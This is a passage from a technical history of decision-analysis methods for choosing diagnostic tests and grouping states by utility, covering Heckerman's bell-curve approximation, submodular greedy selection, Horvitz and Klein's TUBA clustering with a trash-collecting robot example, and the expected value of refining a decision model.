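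Gorry's thesis helps to explain why. He ran his program on nine real patients, with 35 possible diagnoses. Looking one test ahead, it used about 13 of the 33 available tests on average, including seven whose results it had from the start. In all nine cases, its leading diagnosis was the same as when it had every result. Looking further ahead could have saved some tests, but it could hardly have improved the leading diagnosis. The main limitation was the program's probabilities, since the leading diagnosis was correct in only three cases even with every result. Gorry did not try looking further ahead on these patients because it would have taken too much computing.

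His other experiments were less reassuring. In seven simulated cases of bone tumors, he set the loss from missing one type of tumor about 100 times as high as the loss from missing the others. The program then diagnosed that type every time, after only a few tests, even in a case where it gave another type a probability of 0.91. It stopped testing so soon because no single test seemed likely to change the expected loss much, and it didn't evaluate sequences of tests.

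Gorry also tried to save computing time by setting aside any test that didn't look worthwhile by itself, and returning to it only when no other test seemed worth running. This cut the number of possibilities the program examined by about 40 percent. But in one real tumor case, the probability the program gave to the correct diagnosis fell from 0.78 to 0.26.

Later evidence is mixed too. *The Determination of Sequential Strategies of Diagnostic Tests* (published online in 2018) compares shortcuts with the best possible strategy on simulated patients. Some searches that limited both how many tests ahead they looked and how many alternatives they considered at each step cost almost as little as the best strategy. However, Bilgic and Getoor (2011) found on five medical datasets that choosing one feature at a time often led a program to stop too early, because this method missed the combined value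 of several features.

### A bell curve for many tests

The 1991 method applies to a decision with two states and two actions, such as whether to treat a patient who is either ill or healthy. The doctor should treat if the probability of illness is above a threshold.

The method uses the same weights of evidence as the 1989 work on stored answers. If a test is positive with probability α in ill patients and β in healthy ones, a positive result has a weight of ln(α / β) and a negative result has a weight of ln((1 − α) / (1 − β)). As before, the doctor treats if the total weight W is above W*, which is about −0.25 for the patient with chest pain.

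To value a set of tests before seeing any results, she needs the chance that W will end up above W*. The method estimates this chance with a bell curve, as the 1989 work did, and the curve depends only on its mean and variance. For an ill patient, one test contributes

mean = α · ln(α / β) + (1 − α) · ln((1 − α) / (1 − β)),

variance = α(1 − α) · [ln(α(1 − β) / (β(1 − α)))]².

For a healthy patient, β replaces α wherever α appears outside the logarithms. The means and variances of the separate tests add up to the mean μ and variance σ² of W. The chance of treating an ill patient is then the area under the curve above W*:

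P(treat | ill) = 1 − Φ((W* − μ) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which any statistics table gives. The same calculation with the healthy patient's mean and variance gives P(treat | healthy).

Suppose the doctor could order 20 poor tests with independent errors. For an ill patient, W has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.89, so the chance of treatment is 0.77. For a healthy patient, the mean is −0.41, the standard deviation is 0.91 and the chance of treatment is 0.43. Her expected utility is

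0.3 × 0.77 × 0.9 + 0.7 × (0.43 × 0.7 + 0.57 × 1) ≈ 0.817,

compared with 0.76 without the tests. The 20 tests are worth 0.057 together.

For identical tests, it is easy to compare this estimate with the exact value:

| Number of poor tests | Exact value | Bell-curve estimate | Exact value after a cost of 0.002 per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.004 | −0.002 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
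| 10 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.017 |

The estimate wrongly gives a single test a positive value. This error is harmless because the method calculates the value of each test exactly before moving on to larger sets.

If any single test is worth its cost, the program recommends the best one, as a myopic program would. Otherwise it ranks the tests by their value after costs and evaluates the top two, the top three and so on, up to the whole list. If any of these sets is worth its total cost, the program recommends the test at the top of the list and repeats the procedure once the result is known. With 20 tests it evaluates at most 20 sets instead of a million. At a cost of 0.002 each, it would order the first of the poor tests, whereas a myopic program would order none.

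The doctor can stop partway through the set if the results are clear enough, which saves the cost of the remaining tests. Ordering tests one at a time is therefore worth at least as much as ordering the fixed set, so if the set is worth its cost, she is right to continue. But when the program finds no set worth its cost, it may stop too soon, either because it ignores the option of stopping partway or because two tests that are valuable together are far apart in the ranking.

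Heckerman and colleagues assume that the tests are independent once the state is known. They also assume that a cost can be subtracted from the value of a set, which is true only if the decision maker's attitude to risk doesn't change with her wealth. They show how to relax some of the other conditions. Tests may have more than two results, and the program can handle a conclusive result as a separate case. If some tests depend on one another, it can combine them into a single test with many results.

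The decision is harder with more than two diseases, because a single threshold no longer determines it. Heckerman and colleagues suggest grouping the diseases into benign and malignant, as in Pathfinder. This ignores some of the patient's preferences. Findings that were independent given the individual disease also become dependent when only the group is known.

In the hallway light example, each switch is equally likely to be up whether the light is on or off, so every result has a weight of ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. A program that assumes independence adds the two zeros and gives even the pair no value. The method can find weak tests whose weights add up, but it misses tests that have to be interpreted together unless someone has combined them beforehand.

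The 1991 paper does not test the method's accuracy. Heckerman and colleagues hoped that others would compare the method with myopic analysis, and expected the outcome to vary by field. Few people took up the problem in the next decade. In *Non myopic Test selection/value of information*, a message to a mailing list for researchers on uncertainty, Brafman (2002) asked for methods of choosing groups of tests. He said he had found only two relevant references, one of which was the 1993 journal version of the paper.

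### Ranking observations without numbers

Even a myopic program has to calculate the value of every test. In *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, presented in 1996, Kim Leng Poh of the National University of Singapore and Horvitz showed that a program can compare the values of some tests from the structure of an influence diagram, without calculating them.

Suppose smoking affects a patient's risk of artery disease, a scan gives an imperfect picture of the disease, and a typist sometimes makes mistakes in the report of the scan:

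smoking → artery disease → scan → typed report

artery disease → utility ← treatment

The scan tells the doctor about the patient's utility only through the disease. If she already knew whether the patient was ill, the scan would tell her nothing more that mattered. Learning the true state of the disease is therefore worth at least as much as seeing the scan. By the same argument, the scan is worth at least as much as the typed report, and knowing about the disease is worth at least as much as knowing whether the patient smokes:

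disease ≥ scan ≥ report, and disease ≥ smoking.

These relations hold whatever the probabilities and utilities are. For example, if the scan is as accurate as the good test from the chest-pain example and the typist reverses one result in ten, knowing the disease is worth 0.21, the scan 0.141 and the report 0.107. A less accurate scan would lower the last two values but could not reverse the order of the three.

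The general theorem is that if X separates Y from the utility, and the decision affects neither X nor Y, perfect information about X is worth at least as much as perfect information about Y. X separates Y from the utility if, once X is known, Y provides no further information about the utility. One can check this by tracing paths in the diagram. Knowing X blocks a path that runs through it, unless the path's arrows meet head to head at X. If they meet head to head at another variable, the path is already blocked as long as neither that variable nor anything downstream of it has been observed.

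Evidence can therefore change the ranking. Suppose artery disease and gastric ulcer both cause chest pain, but only artery disease affects the utility. Before the doctor asks about pain, learning whether the patient has an ulcer is worth nothing. Once she knows that the patient has pain, finding an ulcer would make artery disease less likely, so learning whether there is one may become valuable.

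To rank all the variables, Poh and Horvitz check only neighboring pairs and pairs with a decision node between them, and then link the results. In the scan example, three checks are enough to show that knowing the disease is also worth at least as much as knowing the report. The method can't compare smoking with the scan, because neither separates the other from the utility. In one of Poh and Horvitz's own examples, which has seven variables, the diagram is enough to decide six of the 21 possible comparisons.

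Costs can also leave the choice open. The doctor can rule out the typed report immediately if it costs more than the scan, but if it is cheaper, she needs numbers to decide whether the saving makes up for the typist's mistakes. Calculating one value can still save work by setting an upper limit on others. Once she knows that perfect information about the disease is worth 0.21, she can reject any scan that costs more than that without estimating its accuracy. Poh and Horvitz suggested using such rankings to decide which parts of a model to improve, but they did not measure how much computation the rankings save.

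### When one at a time is nearly the best

Krause and Guestrin asked how much a program can lose by choosing observations one at a time. They measured the value of an observation by how much it reduces uncertainty instead of by its effect on a decision. Their measure of uncertainty is *entropy*,

entropy = −Σ p · log₂ p, summed over the possible states.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has 0.47 bits. The *information gain* of a set of observations is the entropy before seeing them minus the average entropy afterward.

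Suppose six rooms are each equally likely to be occupied or empty, for a total entropy of 6 bits, and we can afford two of three sensors. Sensor A covers rooms 1 to 3, sensor B covers rooms 4 to 6, and sensor C covers rooms 2 to 5. A *greedy* program, which always picks the sensor that adds the most information next, picks C first and gains 4 bits. Either of the others then adds only 1 bit, for a total of 5. The best pair, A and B, provides all 6 bits.

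The greedy program can't do much worse than this because information gain has diminishing returns here. Sensor A adds 3 bits by itself but only 1 bit after C. A measure F is *submodular* if this always holds, so that for any set S contained in a larger set T, and any observation x outside T,

F(S with x) − F(S) ≥ F(T with x) − F(T).

In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that this property guarantees a good greedy choice, provided that extra observations never reduce F. Suppose the program may make L observations and the best set of that size is worth F*. At any stage, adding all L members of the best set would close the gap between the current value and F*. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains must add up to at least that gap, so at least one of them would close 1/L of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. After L choices, the remaining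 gap is therefore at most

(1 − 1/L)ᴸ · F*,

which is never more than F*/e, or about 37 percent of F*. The greedy set is always worth at least 1 − 1/e of the best one, or about 63 percent. For two observations, the guarantee is 75 percent, and the greedy program with the room sensors gets 83 percent.

Krause and Guestrin proved that information gain is submodular if the observations are independent of one another once the quantities of interest are known. For example, several sensors can measure the same room's temperature as long as their errors are unrelated. They also proved that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the maximum gain in every such problem. If observations have different costs, a program can choose by gain per unit of cost and keep the same guarantee, but it has to repeat the selection starting from every possible group of three observations.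 The work then grows with the fifth power of the number of observations instead of the square.

They tested the approach on temperature sensors in a research laboratory, using five days of readings to choose sensors and the next two days to test predictions. Five sensors chosen for information gain predicted the temperatures of different areas better than 20 chosen by the common rule of always picking the sensor whose own reading is most uncertain. That rule tends to choose sensors at the edge of the building, where part of their range is wasted. The experiment shows the benefit of choosing sensors for information gain, but it doesn't show how close the greedy choice came to the best possible set.

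The guarantee doesn't apply to the two switches because observing them has increasing returns. The first provides 0 bits about the light, and the second then provides 1 bit. The switches also violate the independence condition, since if the light is known to be on, one switch's position reveals the other's. Suppose a program can make two observations, and two weak clues that provide 0.01 bits each are also available. A greedy program chooses the two clues and gets about 0.02 bits, although observing both switches would have provided 1 bit.

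The guarantee also doesn't carry over from information to decisions, even when the tests are independent given the state. For the patient with chest pain, the first poor test provides 0.00612 bits about the illness and the second adds 0.00606, so the returns diminish. But the first test adds 0 to the doctor's expected utility and the second adds 0.009. A program that maximizes information would recommend the first test, which a myopic program that maximizes utility would not. However, information gain doesn't depend on the stakes, so it would be just as high if the threshold were so low that no result could change the decision.

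### Choosing after each result

Krause and Guestrin's guarantee applies to a set of observations chosen in advance, but a doctor can choose each test after seeing the last result. Daniel Golovin and Krause extended the theory to this case in *Adaptive Submodularity* (2011). If the expected benefit of an observation never increases as more results come in, a greedy program that chooses after each result achieves at least 1 − 1/e of what the best plan would achieve with the same number of observations.

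Information gain and decision value can each fail to meet this condition. Golovin, Krause and Debajyoti Ray proposed a substitute in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010). Their program lists every detailed possibility, draws a line between any two that call for different decisions, and chooses the test expected to eliminate the most lines, weighted by probability.

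This solves the two-switch problem. The switches have four equally likely combinations of positions. The light is on in two of them and off in the other two, so four lines connect possibilities that call for different guesses. Seeing either switch eliminates two combinations and leaves only one line. The first look removes three lines and the second removes the last, so the returns diminish and the greedy program looks at both switches.

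When each detailed possibility determines the result of every test, the expected cost of reaching a decision is at most 2 · ln(1/p) + 1 times the lowest achievable, where p is the probability of the least likely possibility. For the switches this factor is about 3.8, although the program achieves the lowest expected cost. If tests can give wrong results, the list of possibilities must be longer, because each combination of a disease and a full set of test results counts as a separate possibility. The longer list can make the calculation much longer and the guarantee much weaker.

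Researchers have since applied the same ideas to language models, which can propose questions that no one listed in advance. In *BED-LLM* (2025), Deepro Choudhury and colleagues had a model suggest several questions, estimated the information gain of each from the model's predictions of the answers, and asked the one with the highest estimate. In games of twenty questions, this worked better than telling the model to ask a good question. The method still looks only one question ahead.

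Horvitz returned to medical testing in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), with Harsha Nori and other colleagues at Microsoft. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a doctor or program starts with a short summary, then has to ask for each further fact and pay for each test. In their system, a language model plays a panel of five doctors. One proposes up to three tests at a time to distinguish the leading diagnoses, and another objects to tests that cost too much.

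Using OpenAI's o3 model, the system reached the correct diagnosis in 80 percent of cases, at an average cost of about $2,400. Without the panel, the same model was right about as often but at an average cost of about $7,850, so most of the benefit came from choosing tests more carefully. Practicing physicians were right in 20 percent of cases, at an average cost of about $2,960, but they had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines. The panel weighs the benefits and costs of tests in words and doesn't calculate their expected value, so the guarantees for greedy selection don't apply to it.

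## 1993: grouping states and actions by their utilities

Pathfinder's groups of diseases came from doctors. In *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization*, presented in 1993, Horvitz and Adrian Klein, a colleague at Rockwell, described how a program could form groups by itself, putting two states together if each available action has about the same utility in both, however different the states look. Their program, TUBA (for utility-based abstraction), takes a table of utilities and produces a hierarchy of groups, from single states up to one group that contains them all. It can group actions in the same way.

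Horvitz and Klein mainly wanted to help engineers decide which details to leave out of a model. They also suggested that a program could change its level of detail while solving a problem, and that many everyday categories may be based on utility.

### The utility span

When a decision maker knows only that one of several states is true, she no longer knows exactly how good each action's outcome will be. The *utility span* measures how much a group hides. For an action A and a group of states C, it is

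span(A, C) = max u(A, H) − min u(A, H), over the states H in C.

The span of the group is the largest span of any action. In the earlier example of the slow and the aggressive lymphoma, correct treatment is worth 1 for either, so its span is 0. Treating the disease as benign is worth 0.9 if the lymphoma is slow and 0.3 if it is aggressive, so its span is 0.6, which is also the span of the group.

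The span of a group of actions is the largest difference in utility between the best and worst actions in the group in any one state. Two antibiotics that work equally well in every patient have a span of 0, and the doctor can prescribe either. Horvitz and Klein also define an *expected span*, which multiplies the difference in each state by that state's probability, so a large difference in a very rare state counts for little.

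### Building a hierarchy

An engineer could set a limit on the span and look for the fewest groups that stay within it. But the number of possible divisions grows quickly, from 203 for six states to about 10⁶⁰ for 60. TUBA therefore uses a standard clustering method, which is much faster than checking them all but may miss the best one.

The program treats each state as a point in space, with one coordinate for each action. The distance between two states is

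D(H₁, H₂) = √( Σ [u(A, H₁) − u(A, H₂)]² ), summed over the actions A.

TUBA starts with each state in its own group. It merges the two closest groups, recalculates the distances and repeats until one group is left. To group actions, it uses one coordinate for each state and can weight the coordinates by the states' probabilities.

The result depends on how one measures the distance between two groups. *Complete linkage* uses their two farthest members and *single linkage* their two closest. Suppose there is only one action, with utilities of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 in four states. Both methods first form two pairs, each with a span of 0.2. Under single linkage, the distance between the pairs is 0.3, the gap between 0.2 and 0.5, so an engineer who accepts distances up to 0.4 would get a single group with a span of 0.7. The pairs stay separate under complete linkage because the distance is then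 0.7. Horvitz and Klein generally prefer complete linkage for this reason.

The engineer picks a level of the hierarchy by setting a tolerance and keeping the groups that form at distances below it. With complete linkage, a group that forms at distance d has a span of at most d, because the distance between two points is at least their difference on any one coordinate.

### A robot that collects trash

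Horvitz and Klein's main example is a robot that roams a computer-science department looking for trash. It can look for a socket to recharge its batteries, beep to ask people where the trash is, wander and record where it sees trash, or gather trash. Its designers distinguish six kinds of location, but want to build sensors that have to tell fewer of them apart.

Each outcome has a score q for how quiet and unobtrusive the robot is and a score r for how efficiently it collects trash. At first the designers care mostly about efficiency and set the utility to 0.1q + 0.9r. Charging in an office has q = 0.9 and r = 0.6, so its utility is 0.63. The full table is:

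| | Hallway | Office | Classroom | Restroom | Stairwell | Closet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Ask | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Wander | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Gather | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.82 |

The office and the classroom are closest, at a distance of 0.18, so TUBA merges them first. The group's span is 0.12, which is the difference between the utilities of wandering in the two locations. The hallway joins next, at a distance of 0.45, and the span rises to 0.39 because charging has a utility of 0.63 in the office but only 0.24 in the hallway. In the example, the designers accept this error and treat the three locations as one, so the robot has to distinguish only four kinds of location.

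If TUBA had merged groups by span instead of distance, the hallway would have joined the restroom first, because that pair has a span of 0.38.

After a few weeks, the department complains that the robot is disrupting classes and meetings. The designers reverse the weights, so that the utility is 0.9q + 0.1r. Asking for help is now worth 0.80 in the hallway and 0.17 in a classroom, where beeping is a nuisance. The office merges first with the restroom, for a span of 0.19, and the designers end up with three groups:

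| Group | Span | Best action in every member |
|---|---|---|
| Office, restroom, classroom | 0.28 | Charge |
| Hallway, stairwell | 0.31 | Ask |
| Closet | 0 | Charge or gather |

These spans come from the paper's table of scores. The labels in its figure are somewhat higher for all but the first mergers.

The rooms look the same as before, so a method that grouped them by appearance would have kept the same groups. TUBA's new groups also fit the robot's decisions well, since one action is best throughout each group. A robot that always knew its location would need even fewer groups, because in the closet, too, charging is as good as any other action.

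The designers can group actions using the same table. With the original weights, charging and gathering form one group, with a span of 0.44, and asking and wandering form another, with a span of 0.32. Horvitz and Klein suggest keeping the action with the highest expected utility from each group, which means gathering and asking if all six locations are equally likely. A robot that knows its location then loses utility only in the restroom, where asking is worth 0.65 and wandering would have been worth 0.70.

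### Lymph-node diseases and their treatments

Horvitz and Klein also applied TUBA to the utilities from Pathfinder. The model covers 3,600 outcomes, one for each combination of 60 diseases and their 60 treatments. In the model, a doctor who treats the wrong disease discovers the mistake after a set time.

The hierarchy of diseases resembles the one that doctors use. It separates infectious and benign diseases from malignant ones, and Hodgkin's from non-Hodgkin's lymphomas, and it gives HIV its own category. In the hierarchy of treatments, however, the treatment for HIV is one of many in the group for infectious and benign diseases. Horvitz and Klein explain that the AIDS treatments of the time had relatively few side effects, and that for many of the diseases in that group, delaying treatment did patients little harm. Giving a patient with one of those diseases the AIDS treatment by mistake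 was therefore about as harmless as giving her the treatment for another disease in the group.

The first result compares how patients with different diseases fare under each treatment, and the second compares how different treatments affect the same patient. Horvitz and Klein do not explain why HIV stands apart from the other diseases. A likely reason is that AIDS was usually fatal in 1993 whatever the doctor did, so its utilities were low for every treatment.

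### Deciding with groups

To use groups in a decision, a program needs a probability and a set of utilities for each group. The probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, as in Pathfinder. The exact utility of an action in a group is an average over its members, weighted by how likely each one is if the group is true:

u(A, C) = Σ P(H | C) · u(A, H), summed over the states H in C.

Suppose the robot, with its original weights, assigns a probability of 0.3 to the hallway, 0.2 to the office, 0.1 to the classroom and 0.4 to the closet. Gathering has an average utility of (0.3 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.49) / 0.6 = 0.615 in the group of the first three and a utility of 0.82 in the closet. Its expected utility is therefore 0.6 × 0.615 + 0.4 × 0.82 = 0.697.

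The robot would also have got 0.697 by using the four locations separately. The exact average always reproduces the full answer, because multiplying u(A, C) by P(C) gives the sum over the individual states. But it saves nothing, because the robot still needed the separate probabilities of the hallway, the office and the classroom, which the groups were supposed to make unnecessary.

Any saving therefore comes from approximating. Horvitz and Klein suggest calculating the averages beforehand, using the states' usual probabilities or their probabilities in a few typical situations. If those probabilities are unavailable, the program can treat all members of a group as equally likely. With averages calculated beforehand, the robot needs only the probability of each group, but the averages are wrong whenever the current mix of locations differs from the assumed one.

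They also describe a cautious test that uses no averages. The program stores each action's lowest and highest utility in each group. It can safely take action A* if

Σ P(C) · min u(A*, H) ≥ Σ P(C) · max u(A, H), for every other action A,

where the sums run over the groups and each minimum or maximum runs over a group's members. In words, the worst case for A* must be at least as good as the best case for any other action.

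A robot can use this test if it is sure it is in the hallway, the office or the classroom, because asking is worth at least 0.73 in each of them and no other action is worth more than 0.70. If it might also be in the closet, where asking is worth only 0.18, the test still succeeds as long as the closet's probability is no more than about 7 percent. Above that, the robot has to find out more about its location or risk a mistake.

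### How large can the mistake be?

Horvitz and Klein don't give a limit on the utility lost by using approximate averages. However, suppose the program approximates an action's average utility in each group by the midpoint between its lowest and highest utility there. The exact average lies between those two values, so the midpoint is off by at most half the difference between them.

Suppose no group has a span larger than s. If the program picks action B over the truly best action, A*, then B's estimated utility is at least as high as A*'s. The estimate for B may be too high by up to s/2 and the estimate for A* too low by up to s/2, so B can be worse than A* by at most s.

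The loss can be as large as one span. Suppose action A is worth 1 in the first state of a group and 0 in the second, and action B is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Both midpoints are 0.5, so the program may pick B when the first state is true and lose 1. If the program treats all members as equally likely instead of using midpoints, the loss can reach nearly two spans in large groups, because the average may lie close to one end of the range.

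*Problem-Driven Scenario Clustering in Stochastic Optimization* (Keutchayan, Ortmann and Rei, 2021) derives a similar limit for much larger planning problems. The cost of a plan chosen with a simplified model exceeds the cost of the best plan by at most twice the model's largest error. For midpoints, the largest error is half a span, so the limit is again one span.

In practice the loss may be far below the limit. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.8 to the group of hallway, office and classroom and 0.2 to the closet:

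| | Estimate from midpoints | True value if the 0.8 is all hallway | True value if the 0.8 is all office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.512 | 0.356 | 0.668 |
| Ask | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.644 |
| Wander | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.632 |
| Gather | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.628 |

The robot asks for help. If the alternative to the closet is the hallway, it should gather instead, and asking loses 0.032. If the alternative is the office, it should charge, and asking loses 0.024. If the alternative is the classroom, asking is best. The limit on the loss is 0.8 × 0.39 = 0.312, about ten times the largest of these losses.

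### Differences that do not matter

The span has a more serious weakness. In the robot's original table, asking is the best action in the stairwell, as it is in the hallway, the office and the classroom. But TUBA keeps the stairwell apart until the fourth of its five mergers, because every action is worth less there than in the office or the classroom. The robot can't change that, so it has no bearing on which action to choose.

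Suppose the designers decide that every outcome in the stairwell is 0.30 better than they had thought. The expected utility of every action then rises by 0.30 times the probability of being in the stairwell. Because all the actions gain the same amount, their ranking can't change, whatever the probabilities are.

The distance between the stairwell and the classroom falls from 0.715 to 0.176, slightly less than that between the office and the classroom, so TUBA would now merge the stairwell and the classroom first. An engineer who followed the original hierarchy might have built a stairwell sensor only because the robot does badly in stairwells.

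The same thing may have separated HIV from the other lymph-node diseases. If a disease has low utilities under every treatment, TUBA will separate it from milder diseases even when the distinction would never change the choice of treatment.

One can repair this by measuring how much worse each action is than the best action in the same state:

loss(A, H) = max u(B, H) − u(A, H), where the maximum runs over all actions B.

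Adding a constant to every utility in a state also adds it to the best one, so the losses stay the same. For three of the robot's locations they are:

| | Office | Classroom | Stairwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Ask | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wander | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Gather | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Together, these locations have a span of 0.58 in utility but only 0.26 in loss. The limit of one span still holds if the program uses the midpoints of the losses and picks the action with the lowest expected loss, because expected losses rank the actions in the same order as expected utilities do. Using losses can also widen the span, which rises from 0.39 to 0.43 for the hallway, the office and the classroom.

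Comparing actions within each state also improves the cautious test. The original test compares the worst case for asking, in the classroom, with the best case for gathering, in the hallway, although the robot can't be in both places. At every location in the group, asking is better than gathering by at least 0.12. Using these differences, the robot can be sure that asking is best until the closet's probability reaches about 16 percent, rather than 7 percent.

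### Later methods that compare actions

Horvitz himself soon considered a measure unaffected by such constants. In *Dynamic Construction and Refinement of Utility-Based Categorization Models*, Poh, Fehling and Horvitz (1999) propose starting with the most detailed categories and repeatedly choosing the merger that most increases, or least reduces, the expected value of the recommended action. A constant added to one state raises this value equally before and after a merger, so it cancels out. They list the idea as future work and do not test it.

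Researchers in *stochastic optimization* later developed a related measure. They study problems such as designing a transport network before demand is known. A planner may have to consider hundreds of possible futures, called scenarios, which correspond to Horvitz's states. Hewitt, Ortmann and Rei (2018), in *Decision-Based Scenario Clustering for Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, measure the distance between two scenarios by the *opportunity cost* of preparing for the wrong one. In terms of utility, it is

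d(H₁, H₂) = [u(A₁, H₁) − u(A₂, H₁)] + [u(A₂, H₂) − u(A₁, H₂)],

where A₁ is the best action in H₁ and A₂ is the best action in H₂. Each bracket compares two actions in the same state, so constants cancel out. The hallway, the office, the classroom and the stairwell are all at distance 0 from one another, because asking is best in each. The restroom is 0.11 from the office, since asking in the restroom loses 0.05 and wandering in the office loses 0.06.

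This measure can instead miss differences that matter, because it considers only the best action for each state. That is enough if the robot will know which group it is in. But when the robot gave a probability of 0.2 to being in the closet, the right action was to gather if the alternative was the hallway and to charge if it was the office. The opportunity-cost distance between the hallway and the office is 0 despite this difference, but the spans of the losses reflect it.

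In *Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction Framework for Power System Stochastic Operation*, Zhuang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) use the opportunity-cost distance to derive a limit on the loss from grouping. Their derivation requires that only identical scenarios have a distance of 0, but the hallway and the office have a distance of 0 and aren't identical. The limit therefore doesn't hold for every problem, although their method may still work well in practice.

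Other researchers kept closer to TUBA. In each group, Keutchayan and colleagues look for a representative scenario whose cost under its own best plan is close to the group's average cost under that plan. Adding a constant to one scenario's costs can therefore still change the groups. But one of their examples shows why using costs can be better than grouping scenarios that look alike. Each of its four scenarios is described by two numbers, and the cost depends almost entirely on the numbers' sizes, not their signs. Their method pairs scenarios on opposite sides of zero and finds the best plan, which costs 1.475. A standard method that pairs neighboring scenarios leads to a plan that costs 2.475.

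### Does grouping save time?

Horvitz and Klein's paper demonstrates the hierarchies but doesn't report running times or compare a program's decisions before and after grouping. TUBA also needs the complete table of utilities before it can simplify anything, so an expert would still have to supply all 3,600 values for the lymph-node model. Any savings could come only afterward, from simpler sensors, fewer probabilities or faster calculations.

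The later studies did measure the benefits, but they used the opportunity-cost distance instead of TUBA's. Hewitt and colleagues tested their method on 20 network-design problems with 128 scenarios each. They divided the scenarios into two to 15 groups, and gave CPLEX, a leading commercial solver, up to ten hours for each full problem. For every number of groups, the grouped method was faster on average and found plans about 4 to 9 percent cheaper than CPLEX's.

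In Zhuang and colleagues' main test, the operator of a local electricity network has to buy power a day ahead without knowing the next day's wind, sunshine, demand and prices. They reduced 400 scenarios to six, and the resulting plan cost only 0.09 percent more than the best plan for all 400. But to calculate the distances, they first had to evaluate each scenario's best plan in every scenario, which meant solving 160,000 small problems. These problems are independent, so many computers can share the work.

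In *A scenario-cluster-based and enhanced progressive hedging algorithm* (2026), Dan Dije, Djeumou Fomeni and colleagues applied the approach to choosing a set of items with a limited total weight, when the items' later weights and values are uncertain and some pairs are worth more together. Their fastest version, which kept one representative scenario from each group, took about seven minutes on average across 800 generated problems. They estimate that its solutions were within 2.4 percent of the best possible on average. The solver CPLEX, run on the full problems under comparable conditions, could guarantee only that its solutions were within 36 percent of the best possible.

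## 1993 to 1994: deciding which part of a model to refine

TUBA simplifies a complete model, but an analyst more often starts with a small, rough one and has to decide which part to improve. Kim Leng Poh, then finishing a doctorate at Stanford, worked on this problem with Horvitz. In *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, presented in 1993, they proposed estimating what each improvement is worth before making it.

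Watson and Brown had put a value on further analysis in 1978, and Heckerman had come close to the idea in 1987. *A Perspective on Confidence and its use in Focusing Attention*, which he wrote with Holly Jimison, observes that a person who isn't fully confident in a probability or utility might make better decisions by modeling it further, and weighs that benefit against the cost of the extra modeling. Poh and Horvitz added a common measure for several kinds of improvement, so that an analyst could compare them.

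### The expected value of refinement

Before refining a model, the analyst doesn't know what the refined model will look like. If she can assign a probability to each model M that a refinement R might produce, the *expected value of refinement* (EVR) is

EVR(R) = Σ P(M | R) · max EU(A | M) − max Σ P(M | R) · EU(A | M),

where the sums run over the possible models and each maximum runs over the actions. The first term is the average value of refining and then choosing the best action. The second is the value of choosing now, using what she expects the refinement to show on average. As with a medical test, a refinement that can't change the decision is worth nothing.

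Poh and Horvitz illustrate the method with a host who is deciding whether to hold a party outdoors or indoors. He could improve his model in five ways:

| Refinement | In the party example |
|---|---|
| Better probabilities | Think harder about the chance of rain |
| Better utilities | Work out how good an indoor party would be |
| Finer states | Split rain into downpour and drizzle |
| New actions | Consider the porch |
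| New conditioning variables | Take wind speed into account |

They distinguish *quantitative* refinement, which revises probabilities and utilities; *conceptual* refinement, which revises the definitions of states and actions; and *structural* refinement, which adds or removes variables that the state depends on.

### Where to hold the party

The host puts the probability of rain at 0.4 and has these utilities:

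| | Rain (0.4) | Sun (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Indoors | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

If he stops refining the model here, he holds the party indoors. Poh and Horvitz calculate the EVR of four refinements, but several of their printed results don't follow from their inputs, so the calculations below start from those inputs.

The host expects that more thought would give him a probability of rain between 0.3 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. If the probability is π, outdoors is worth 1 − π and indoors is worth 0.57 + 0.1π. These are equal when π = 0.43 / 1.1, or 0.391. He has a 45.5 percent chance of ending up below that point and moving the party outdoors. The gain from moving would be 0.10 at π = 0.3 and shrink steadily to 0 at 0.391, so it averages 0.05. The EVR is 0.455 × 0.05 = 0.0227. The paper gives 0.0224 because it places the switching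 point at 0.38.

If he refines the utilities instead, the probability of rain stays at 0.4. More thought would put the utility of an indoor party between 0.62 and 0.72 in rain and between 0.52 and 0.62 in sun, so its expected utility would lie between 0.56 and 0.66. He would move the party outdoors if that fell below 0.60. Between 0.56 and 0.60, the probability density rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 / 0.06, or 16.7, so the chance of moving is ½ × 0.04 × 16.7, or one-third. When he moves, the average gain is a third of 0.04, or 0.0133. The EVR is therefore one-third of 0.0133, or 0.0044.

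The printed value is 0.0273, about six times as high. Between 0.60 and 0.61, the paper uses the formula for the wrong side of the curve, and its probabilities add up to 1.04. The paper also draws the curve as a triangle, although the true curve has a flat top. That alone would only have changed the answer to 0.0043.

A downpour and drizzle each have a probability of 0.2. An outdoor party is still worth 0 in a downpour, but the host expects to value it at 0.05 to 0.15 in drizzle. He expects to value an indoor party at 0.67 to 0.77 in a downpour and 0.57 to 0.67 in drizzle. Overall, the outdoor party is then worth between 0.61 and 0.63, averaging 0.62, and the indoor party between 0.59 and 0.63, averaging 0.61. The host holds the party outdoors unless the indoor value turns out higher.

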